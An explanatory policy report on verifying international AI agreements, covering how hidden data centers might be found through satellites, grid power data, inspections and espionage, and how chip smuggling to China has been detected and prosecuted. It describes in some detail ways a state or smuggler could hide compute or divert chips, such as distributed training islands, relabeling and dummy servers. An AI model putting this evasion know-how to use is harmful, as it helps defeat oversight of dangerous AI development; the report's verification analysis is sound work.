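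So the original 15% reflected how much work researchers had done, not a limit on what they could find. But these results are weak evidence about hidden sites, because Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a company announcement, a news story or another database, and only then studies the images and permits. A government building a secret cluster would suppress all of these except the images. Most of the missing 54% is probably ordinary equipment that nobody has cataloged yet, including equipment at many sites below 100 MW.

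Researchers have had more success tracing owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to specific companies. It attributed about 1.1 million more to China without naming a company, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

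A million is a high limit, because a million H100s running at 40% of full speed would perform $10^{27}$ FLOP, the highest of the proposed thresholds, in about 29 days. The limit also holds only if no chip with a known owner is in a hidden site. A state could secretly take chips from a well-known national company without changing the ownership records, so an agreement would need owners to show where their chips are. Following chips through trade is a separate job for customs and export-control officials.

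### Reading the electricity grid

AI training draws steady power day and night, and electricity companies record what their customers use. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that these records can reveal much. A constant 10 MW stands out, but the customer might be a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. A constant 100 kilowatts (kW), enough for 100 H100s, would in their view go unnoticed among millions of medium-sized American businesses.

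In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (November 2026), Parshall is much more optimistic. He considers whether analysts could find a site with only 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could go unregistered under the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for MIRI. With cooling, such a site would draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average, so the estimate of "millions" of comparable businesses is probably too high.

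Most of those 943,000 buildings also use power differently from a training site. Analysts can compare them by load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. A typical business closes at night and has a load factor of around 0.5, while a training site's is close to 1. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, Parshall found only six with a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. The sample was not representative, but a model designed to represent the whole country produced even fewer. A small training site with its own meter would therefore be easy to pick out for a visit.

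A utility can also detect an operator who bypasses the meter. The power entering a line must equal the power its customers use plus small losses, so the utility can detect an unmetered load from a persistent gap. British Columbia's electricity company compared readings from about 9,000 devices to find cannabis growers who were stealing power. By Parshall's estimate, there were about 4,000 of these sites at the peak, each using about as much power as 16 H100s. The company eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

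This is strong evidence that utilities can find small loads that people are trying to hide. Their power data is less useful for finding chips inside a larger business, where the meter records only the building's total use. For those cases, Parshall calculates how many buildings inspectors would have to visit to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a secret network. In many scenarios they would need about 30,000 visits a year, roughly as many as American workplace safety inspectors already make.

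Large clusters would be easier to find by this method. Parshall estimates that performing $10^{27}$ FLOP within two years would take about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 MW, on generous assumptions about their performance. If a site had to use at least five times as much power as the chips to hide them, only around fifty industrial sites in the United States would qualify. They include refineries, steel mills and chip factories, and inspectors could visit all of them.

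About half of those sites, however, generate their own electricity, and Parshall leaves off-grid power for later work. Parshall is mainly concerned with well-funded private groups, whose own government could order utilities to help find them. But a government that is itself cheating can withhold or alter the utilities' records. Grid analysis is therefore a good way for a state to police its own territory, but it works poorly for checking on a rival unless the rival lets foreigners install and read some of the meters.

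### False alarms

An agency that searches a whole country will flag many innocent buildings. Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that analysts have 1,000 candidate buildings and five of them hide AI clusters. Their test catches 95% of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 5% of the other buildings. On average it will flag 4.75 real clusters and about 50 innocent buildings, so the chance that any flagged building is guilty is

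$$\frac{5 \times 0.95}{5 \times 0.95 + 995 \times 0.05} \approx 8.7\%.$$

Inspectors would have to visit about 55 buildings, which is feasible. If the same five clusters were among 20,000 candidates, the test would still detect 4.75 of them on average, but it would also flag about 1,000 buildings that contain no cluster. The chance that a flagged building contains one would fall to about 0.5%.

These two cases roughly match real conditions at different power thresholds. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten used these figures. The first is probably an undercount, especially for China, and both predate most of the AI building boom. The true number of candidates would be higher because factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can resemble data centers.

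A second test helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes. Suppose analysts check the flagged buildings against power records, with the same 95% and 5% rates. Of the original 1,000 buildings, about seven would remain, and four or five of those would be hidden data centers. Of the 20,000, about 54 would remain, each with an 8% chance of being a hidden data center. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellites and power records for this reason. They describe the two as independent, but they are not fully independent for the buildings that matter most. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, would probably be flagged by both tests because it has unusual cooling and a flat power load.

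The search can also miss sites. Even at a 95% detection rate, there is a 23% chance that the first test overlooks at least one of the five clusters, and each further test that a building must fail before it is flagged raises the chance of a miss. If a single hidden cluster is enough for a dangerous training run, the agency should accept more false alarms and pay for more inspections. Baker and colleagues likewise expect satellite images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. A rival without inspection rights would have to accept the uncertainty or make an accusation that would probably be wrong.

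### Under the sea

Some researchers have worried that a state might hide a data center from cameras by putting it on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) reviews existing underwater data centers, considers whether one could support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, and makes rough physical estimates of how far away its heat and sound would be detectable. The paper does not include any sensor tests.

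Underwater data centers exist, but they are small. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran a 240 kW steel capsule with 864 servers off Scotland's Orkney islands. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, yet the company dropped the project in 2024. China's Highlander operates two commercial capsules off Hainan with about 400 servers each. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 150 MW, or up to 200 MW with denser equipment, and would fill 75 to 100 capsules.

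Such a project would be harder to maintain than to power or cool. Submarine cables already carry much larger loads, and seawater is an excellent coolant. But when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, training on 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a connector, cleaning it and plugging it back in, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install many spare chips and connections instead, but Teague and colleagues expect this to cause severe delays and high costs.

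Once built, the cluster would be hard to detect by its heat. The rise in water temperature is roughly

$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{C \times v \times w \times h},$$

where $P$ is the heat released each second, $C$ the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of water by one degree, and $v \times w \times h$ the volume of water that flows past the site each second (its speed times the width and depth of the warmed layer). In nearly still water, Teague and colleagues calculate a rise of at least 0.7°C for a 150 MW site, which a satellite might pick up. Along most open coasts, currents would dilute the heat until it was smaller than the sea's natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. The satellites that measure sea temperature accurately also have coarse resolution.

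Sound travels better, but its source is hard to identify. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and an underwater microphone might detect them from 5 to 20 kilometers away. Most of that range falls within the 22 kilometers of coastal water over which a state has sovereignty. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so a listener would need sonar pictures of the seabed to confirm the source. Surveying there without permission would be risky, and Teague and colleagues suggest that an agreement explicitly provide for it.

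Optical and radar satellites cannot see a capsule 30 meters underwater, but they can see the shipyards that build pressure hulls and the ships that lay cables. Only about 60 cable ships exist, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a site would need. Commercial ships normally broadcast their positions, so a cable ship that switched off its transmitter near a coast would attract attention. Repeated maintenance visits after construction might also attract attention. However, monitors would miss a cable that a state had laid before the agreement or passed off as part of another project.

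### Underground and disguised sites

Teague and colleagues think two other hiding places are more likely. In a mine or an excavated cavern, technicians could repair the machines normally, and the digging might pass for ordinary mining or civil engineering. A data center disguised as a factory would be easier still, because trucks, workers and deliveries look normal at a factory. Once running, either might be easier to detect than an underwater cluster, but its construction would look much less suspicious.

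Agencies can still see the digging for an underground site, as Western agencies did at Fordow, and Scher and Thiergart note that they already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction. A buried data center also has to get rid of as much heat as one on the surface, through air shafts or water pipes, and a 150 MW site would need a lot of both. Fordow is an imperfect precedent, however, because enrichment plants are rare and a secret one has hardly any innocent explanation, while a well-ventilated tunnel might be a mine, a military store or a legitimate data center.

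Close-range sensors can add evidence about a suspect site. They pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, and vibration from compressors and fans, and seismic instruments can register underground machinery that satellites cannot detect. Because the sensors have to be near the building and an operator could dampen the vibration, Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. Without the host's permission, an agency would have to plant the sensors secretly, and if it could do that, it might learn more from someone who worked inside.

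### Many small sites

All of these estimates assume that the chips are in one place. In ordinary training, the chips need fast connections because they update one shared copy of the model after every batch of data. With DiLoCo, a newer method, developers divide the chips into groups called "islands". Each island trains its own full copy of the model for a while, and then the islands combine their updates. Because the islands communicate less often, they can be in different cities.

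Ten thousand H100s could therefore be split into 625 islands of 16, each far too small for a satellite search to find. But every island needs enough memory for the whole model, so a treaty that limits memory, as MIRI's draft does, also limits the model's size. A smaller model has to be trained for longer to perform equally well. Parshall finds that the other losses from splitting the work are minor, except when there are many islands with little memory and slow connections.

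Spreading the chips out also gives inspectors more chances. If $k$ of $N$ candidate buildings hide clusters and inspectors visit $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^k.$$

Suppose again that there are 20,000 candidates. Inspectors would need about 9,000 random visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site if there were five, but only about 590 if there were 100. They could reduce both numbers by using power records to choose which buildings to visit first. Finding one site could be decisive because each island contains a complete copy of the model, although it would not by itself stop the other 99.

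This advantage depends on having inspectors who can enter hundreds of ordinary businesses. A government could arrange that at home to catch a private group, but it is much harder to imagine China letting American inspectors do it across its territory, or the United States letting Chinese inspectors do the same. A rival relying on satellites would gain nothing from the larger number of sites, because it couldn't distinguish any of them from ordinary businesses.

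### Falling compute needs

Hidden data centers get harder to find each year because better algorithms let developers train the same model on fewer chips. Parshall uses a rate of threefold improvement a year at today's pace and 50% a year under a treaty that slowed research. At the faster rate, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in a little over four. A data center with 10,000 H100s is near the limit of what satellites can reliably find, and one with 1,000 is well below it. At the slower rate, each tenfold reduction would take nearly six years, so a treaty that slowed research on algorithms would also give its monitors more time.

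More efficient chips have a similar effect, because analysts detect power and cooling. Huawei's site at Horinger uses about 2.1 kW of power for computing per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI says has the most computing capacity of any site in the database, uses about 0.85 kW. Ten megawatts would run fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents with Huawei's equipment and nearly 12,000 at Colossus 2. A country limited to less efficient chips therefore has more trouble hiding a cluster of a given capacity.

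Even an agreement that everyone obeyed could become harder to verify over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a pause in which countries stop advancing their AI models but keep adding declared computing capacity. A country that broke the pause could use this added capacity to catch up with the most advanced models faster than it could have at the start. The others would have less time to respond, so they would need to monitor more closely. The cost of that monitoring might eventually exceed what both sides were willing to pay.

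The best time to search is therefore at the beginning of an agreement, while a dangerous training run still needs a large site and the pool of unaccounted-for chips is small enough to investigate. A state that expected to cheat would know this and might start hiding chips during the negotiations.

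## What people and networks reveal about a secret AI project

A state that hides chips needs people to buy the equipment, falsify the records, wire the building and run the training, and any of them could talk. Satellites and power meters might lead an agency to a suspicious building, but the agency usually needs a person or a computer file to show what the building is for. Baker and colleagues rely on such evidence in three of the six "layers" they propose for verifying an AI agreement, and one of those three is spying by national intelligence agencies.

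### Six layers, and how independent they are

| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a trustworthy record of what it has computed | Current chips are not secure enough, and states may have to replace old ones |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the operator's declarations | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
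| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how hard the chips are working, and trusted machines repeat part of the declared work | Researchers have not solved several technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations through a protected channel | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees, who may contradict one another | Results depend on how well employees can lie |
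| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepts and hacking | It is adversarial, hard for others to check and of uncertain effectiveness |

A set of methods counts as a layer only if it can test four claims: that operators describe their declared computing accurately, that this computing follows the rules, that no undeclared work happens at declared sites, and that no undeclared sites exist. In principle, each layer could therefore verify an agreement on its own. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement rather than a layer because they consider them too easy to evade.

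The layers are "largely independent" in that a trick that defeats one should not defeat another. If an operator rigged the power meters, the technician who helped could still report it. As an illustration, if each of the six layers missed half of all violations and the misses were unrelated, fewer than 2% of violations would escape all six.

That figure is too optimistic for any agreement signed soon. Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers draw on the same workforce, so if the staff are loyal and closely watched, whistleblower programs, interviews and the recruitment of agents could all fail together. Interception and hacking could still work, since neither requires an insider's help.

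### What spying could find

An engineer working secretly for a foreign service could describe a hidden training run, including the model, the number of chips and who ordered the work. Intercepted calls might include a manager arranging night shifts or a technician asking a supplier about failed parts. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that financial intelligence could pick up chip rentals and hiring. The most direct evidence would probably come from hacking, because a copy of the cluster's job schedule would show how many chips had run and for how long. But a careful state would keep that schedule on a network with no outside connection.

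A diverted shipment involves more outsiders. A freight clerk might tell a case officer (an intelligence officer who recruits and handles agents) that the crates went to a different city. Signals intelligence agencies could intercept a broker's messages to the real buyer, and a hacked warehouse database could show serial numbers of hardware that never reached the declared data center.

Tampering with a monitoring device takes rare skills, so agencies have a short list of people to watch. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed thought only a handful of American groups do very good research on attacking hardware, and put the whole American field at 100 to 200 people. Another estimated at least 200 in Europe. If several of these researchers stopped publishing and took unexplained government jobs, a foreign agency would have reason to investigate. It might then intercept conversations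 between engineers about how to fake a reading, or break into the operator's network and compare the device's original log with the one inspectors received. Sabotaging the design of an existing chip would be harder to conceal, because manufacturers require several layers of approval and test chips for anomalies.

Human sources can also invent things, as Curveball did about Iraq's germ-warfare trucks. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, warns in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the agency's journal, that language models make this easier. Mulligan describes how an official with a plausible job title could use a model to generate a backstory and a steady supply of false reports. An existing agent could give a model real names, organizational structures and details of colleagues' work, and get back believable stories to sell. Many case officers know too little about AI to recognize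 valuable information, so they would presumably have trouble spotting fabrications too. An agency should therefore treat a source's story as a lead until an intercept, a document or a shipping record supports it.

### Agents, whistleblowers and interviews

A recruited agent secretly works for a foreign government, usually breaking their own country's law. A whistleblower decides to report a violation, and an agreement could provide a reporting channel that the whistleblower's own government has accepted. Inspectors choose whom to interview, and an employee who wants to keep the secret may still reveal it.

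Mulligan expects some AI researchers to respond to an appeal to help the West beat China, but thinks others will care far more about the danger of the technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, relies on the same concern to motivate whistleblowers.

In a police state, a telephone hotline is not enough for whistleblowers, and encrypted internet services don't help an employee whose computer is compromised or whose screen is on camera. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that states regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so guards outside could not tell who had talked. Inside, employees could read what their employer had declared about the employees' work. An employee unaware of any violation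 might still notice that the declared number of chips was wrong.

The state could send impostors or leave people out. Inspectors could check the group against publication records and test whether the visitors knew their supposed jobs. Inviting everyone would be impractical, since companies such as the chip manufacturer TSMC have around 100,000 employees.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied why people reported wrongdoing in other industries. At least 87% of the whistleblowers had moral motives, and employers retaliated against 57% to 67%. Money was part of the motive in 27% of cases, although rewards were rarely offered. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects.

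Two of the findings are discouraging for an AI agreement. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date was known, it lasted a median of about three years, while a forbidden training run could be over in a month. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside their own organization. In a secret government project, security staff would then know whom to watch. The findings probably understate the problem, because the sample contains only well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded, and 73% of them took place in the United States.

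The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Interviews work best when inspectors can compare answers, because five technicians who have rehearsed the same false story may still disagree about when the new servers arrived. Lie detectors add little so far. The CIA and NSA require polygraph tests for their own personnel, but Scher notes that scientists have not established them as reliable screening tools. Mulligan cites an AI system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98%, it would wrongly flag about 20 of every 1,000 honest employees. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detection because governments could abuse it.

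### How many people would have to keep the secret

Baker and colleagues estimated how many people know about a large AI project by counting the names that developers credited on three models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

These are historical figures, and the companies defined contributors differently. The lists probably leave out many people who could expose a hidden project, including construction crews, maintenance staff and suppliers' employees. GPT-4's list also excludes Microsoft, which provided the computing infrastructure. On the other hand, a secret project would have a reason to keep its staff small, which the developers of these commercial products did not.

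A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why staff size matters. If each of $n$ insiders independently has a chance $p$ of exposing the project in a year, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1%, a project with 300 insiders has about a 95% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 insiders has about an 18% chance. The length of time matters as much as the number of insiders. If the 300 must keep the secret for only one month, the chance of exposure falls to about 22%, although building the site would normally add many months during which someone could talk.

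This calculation is weak because it assumes that insiders act independently. A government that hides a project will choose staff it trusts, read their messages and restrict their travel, which affects all of them at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the vetting works, leaving each insider with a 0.1% yearly chance of exposing the project, and a 50% chance that it fails, leaving each with a 1.9% chance. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 300 exposes the project within a year drops from 95% to about 63%, because vetting that works keeps nearly all of them loyal. If the vetting were certain to work, the chance would be only 26%.

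Dividing up the work means that even fewer people know about a violation. Three hundred people may build and run a data center while only 20 know that it breaks an agreement. Letting employees check declarations is meant to counter this, but it can't help with workers whom the state never sends to the inspectors.

Strict security does not guarantee secrecy, though. Intelligence accounted for a fifth of the cases in Beri and Baker's sample, more than any other industry. The NSA, whose staff had all passed background checks and polygraph tests, appears three times. Still, Baker and colleagues say it is unclear whether rewards and protection could overcome a major state effort to divide up the work and ensure loyalty.

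### Doubts about the intelligence layer

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that spying is adversarial, and that a state that catches a foreign agent in its laboratory may suspect the real aim was to steal the model. They reply that states already spy on each other, whereas giving an international body the power to spy would create new risks. This reply is partly persuasive, but an agreement would also give agencies a respectable reason to spy on laboratories more than they do now.

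The findings are also hard for third parties to check. Baker and colleagues suggest that weaker states rely on rivals to expose each other, which fails when both rivals stay silent. Their advice on ambiguous evidence is more useful. A state that suspects another could ask for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks, and in an extreme case ask the suspect to switch off its clusters temporarily. The original intelligence could stay secret because the later steps would produce evidence that others could examine.

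The effectiveness of spying is uncertain, but Baker and colleagues point out that spies don't have to catch the violation itself. A state needs accomplices to bypass a chip's security features or alter a sensor, and each accomplice is another potential source. Spying and hardware checks therefore make each other harder to defeat, but only once the hardware checks exist.

Other researchers are more hopeful, but they don't have much more evidence. Scher judges whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the methods most likely to find covert projects, but describes this assessment as informal. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that public information gives little basis for estimating what agencies can achieve by combining all their methods. These views are compatible because spying could be the best tool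 available and still fail often.

### Fewer witnesses, faster analysis

All of this depends on AI research needing many people, which is changing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader measure, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

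It is less clear how much more each person now gets done with AI. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, but the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled each person's output, though some colleagues disagree.

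If a state used such gains to shrink a secret project from 300 insiders to 150, the yearly chance of exposure in the simple calculation would fall from 95% to 78%, or to 53% with 75 insiders. Leading AI companies have not used the gains this way so far and still employ thousands of researchers. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that automation could lead companies to involve fewer people, and a government hiding a project has a much stronger reason to do so. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Scher considers the end point, where AI can do the research itself and a secret project needs only computing power.

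AI research is not yet fully automated. People still choose the research directions at Anthropic, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Even after full automation, Baker and colleagues expect a project to need leaders, people to build and maintain the data center, and perhaps human overseers. Agencies would then have to recruit more electricians and fewer scientists as sources. An electrician can confirm that a hall is full of servers but may not know what they are computing.

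Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AI models used as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating state would remove that training, but the people who removed it would become potential witnesses.

AI also helps intelligence agencies look for secret projects. The CIA's deputy director said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and has since used AI to produce an intelligence report for the first time (Government Executive, 2026). The agency also plans to use AI tools to sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts. With AI, an agency that intercepts a million calls a day but has linguists for only a few thousand could search all of them for talk of a hidden cluster.

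The state with the secret can use the same technology. Mulligan describes cameras and face recognition that trace a case officer's movements for weeks, and software that rapidly processes recordings of suspected spies. A state could also generate ten fake telephone calls for every real one, and a human source might know which intercepted call was real. Mulligan therefore argues that human intelligence will become more important, but concedes that its overall value falls as fewer people have access to secrets.

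For a small, disciplined project, automation probably favors the state that is hiding it. Twenty people in one building have little need to telephone each other, so faster analysis would have few conversations to work with. The AI itself may be easier to spy on. AI agents that do research together pass instructions and results to one another as text, so an intruder in the network could read the project's work almost as it happened. If the state cut that network off from the outside world, a foreign agency would need someone inside to carry the files out.

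## Chip export controls: a working test of intelligence-led enforcement

Even a secret project with only twenty people needs chips, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to control where the most advanced ones go. Anyone sending them to China or certain other countries needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS and other American agencies also look for chips shipped without a license. This effort is the nearest existing example of a state trying to track AI hardware across borders.

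The United States imposed the chip export controls on its own to keep an advantage over China, and they don't limit what American companies may build, so they are not arms control. Washington changes them as its interests change. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China to case-by-case review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States, and the buyer had to prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips. An American chip in a Chinese data center is therefore not always evidence of smuggling.

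### A diverted shipment, from order to discovery

Smuggling usually begins with an order that looks legal. A buyer in China finds or creates a company in a country that faces looser rules, often Singapore or Malaysia, and that company buys servers from a manufacturer or reseller. The servers go to a freight forwarder's warehouse, where workers may relabel them before shipping them on as ordinary computer parts. Each step leaves evidence, but different organizations hold it.

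| Stage | Possible evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A new company with hidden owners and no customers | The seller, company registries |
| Export | Declared contents, value and recipient | US Customs and Border Protection, BIS |
| Transit | A second shipment soon after the first arrives | Customs services of the transit countries |
| Payment | Money from someone other than the named buyer | Banks, FinCEN and its foreign counterparts |
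| Installation | Servers missing from the stated address | BIS, through end-use checks |
| Arrival in China | Intercepted messages, informants' reports, satellite images | NSA, CIA, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency |

Most of these records look innocent on their own. They become useful when they contradict one another, for instance when a customs form names a Malaysian buyer but the payment came from Shanghai. Somebody has to compare the records to find these contradictions, and those of later sales are in countries that may have no reason to check them. BIS has too few resources to follow such trails, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

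In an end-use check, an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. The official usually needs the host country's consent and may find the servers still in boxes.

### Three prosecutions

In August 2025 the US Justice Department charged two people who ran a small California company with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, including H100s, to China. Export records showed at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. According to the complaint, the payments came from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024, and none came from the freight companies. Investigators also found messages on seized phones about using Malaysia to get around the controls.

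A larger case became public on 8 December 2025, when the department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The company had received more than $50 million from China, so the bank records again pointed to a different customer from the one in the shipping papers.

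In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and the indictment alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers in place of the missing ones. If so, counting machines is not enough for an end-use check, and inspectors would also have to switch some on and compare serial numbers with the seller's records.

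A Senate Banking Committee document cites the last two cases to dispute an earlier public claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The cases are stronger evidence of smuggling than of how agencies discover it. Prosecutors use court papers to explain how they expect to prove a charge, and the government would have good reason to leave out any intercept or informant that first led investigators to a company.

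Prosecutions also don't show how many chips got through. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organization, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If the chips were all H100s in one place, 10,000 could complete a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in about a month, and 140,000 could complete one of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about three weeks. In practice smugglers sell to many buyers, so the estimate is weak evidence of the size of any single cluster. It also covers only 2024, before the largest alleged diversions.

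### Placing intelligence officers beside export officials

Chung (2025), a former American intelligence officer and then a fellow at CNAS, argues in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* that BIS gets intelligence too late. It arrives in occasional emails, briefing books and calls, or through temporary teams investigating a particular company. BIS's Information Triage Unit reviews intelligence on foreign buyers, but Chung considers it under-resourced and underused.

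In September 2025, Chung proposed a remedy: a small team of about ten people from the CIA, the NSA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Treasury's financial intelligence office would work at BIS every day. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would lend secure rooms and computers, which BIS lacks. If the NSA intercepted a broker's message about a new shell company, an official could hold up the company's license or add it to the Unverified List of foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS can't confirm. The team would also remove sensitive details from some intelligence and warn sellers about suspicious names, routes and payment methods. Chung also wanted closer intelligence sharing with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea because they make chips or chipmaking equipment.

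Companies might stop confiding in BIS if they thought intelligence agencies would read what they told it. Chung proposes separating company reports from intelligence work and having independent inspectors check the separation. The Commerce Department also has to both promote and restrict American exports, which Chung blames for stalling several tougher measures. Better intelligence would help only partly with this conflict, because analysts could show that a buyer is a shell company but couldn't make the department block the sale.

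It is unclear whether BIS has set up such a team. A related measure, the "Affiliates Rule", took effect on 29 September 2025, five days after the article appeared. It extended restrictions on listed companies to firms they owned at least half of, so a listed company could no longer avoid the restrictions just by creating a subsidiary. Six weeks later BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* says the suspension was part of a trade deal under which China paused restrictions on rare earths and magnets.

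### Asking a chip where it is

American authorities have hidden trackers in some server shipments, but resellers in Asia reportedly remove them, according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*. A tracking function in the chip's own software would be harder to remove. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes an optional Nvidia program that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communications.

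The method works because a signal can't travel faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a trusted server sends a question and the chip's reply arrives $t$ milliseconds later, the signal has made the trip twice, so the distance $d$ in kilometers is at most

$$d \leq \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t.$$

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometers of it. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow one might come from a distant chip or a busy network. The reply must also be digitally signed with a secret key inside the chip. If someone extracted that key, a machine in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Chips in boxes or on a closed network wouldn't answer,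 so an official would have to inspect them in person.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make some form of checking compulsory. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026 as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the amendment becoming law. The mechanism could be a location check like the one above, a regular inspection, or a statement from a trustworthy American company that its chips are all accounted for. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, could also keep a register of each chip's location and user. Officials would not have to require a remote "kill switch" or hardware changes, and the requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States.

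The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. In early December the bill had bipartisan support but was not yet law.

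China has already shown suspicion of such checks. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the company's chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely, as Schneier (2025) notes in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Nvidia denied the claims. Assurances about a kill switch may not help much, because a government that distrusts the manufacturer can't easily confirm what is in the software.

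### Chips that never cross the border

A Chinese company can also rent chips in Malaysia and train a model on them over the internet. Customs officers see only a legal shipment to Malaysia, and a location check would correctly show that the chips are still there. Senator Tim Scott raised reports of this practice in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at a Senate hearing in December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

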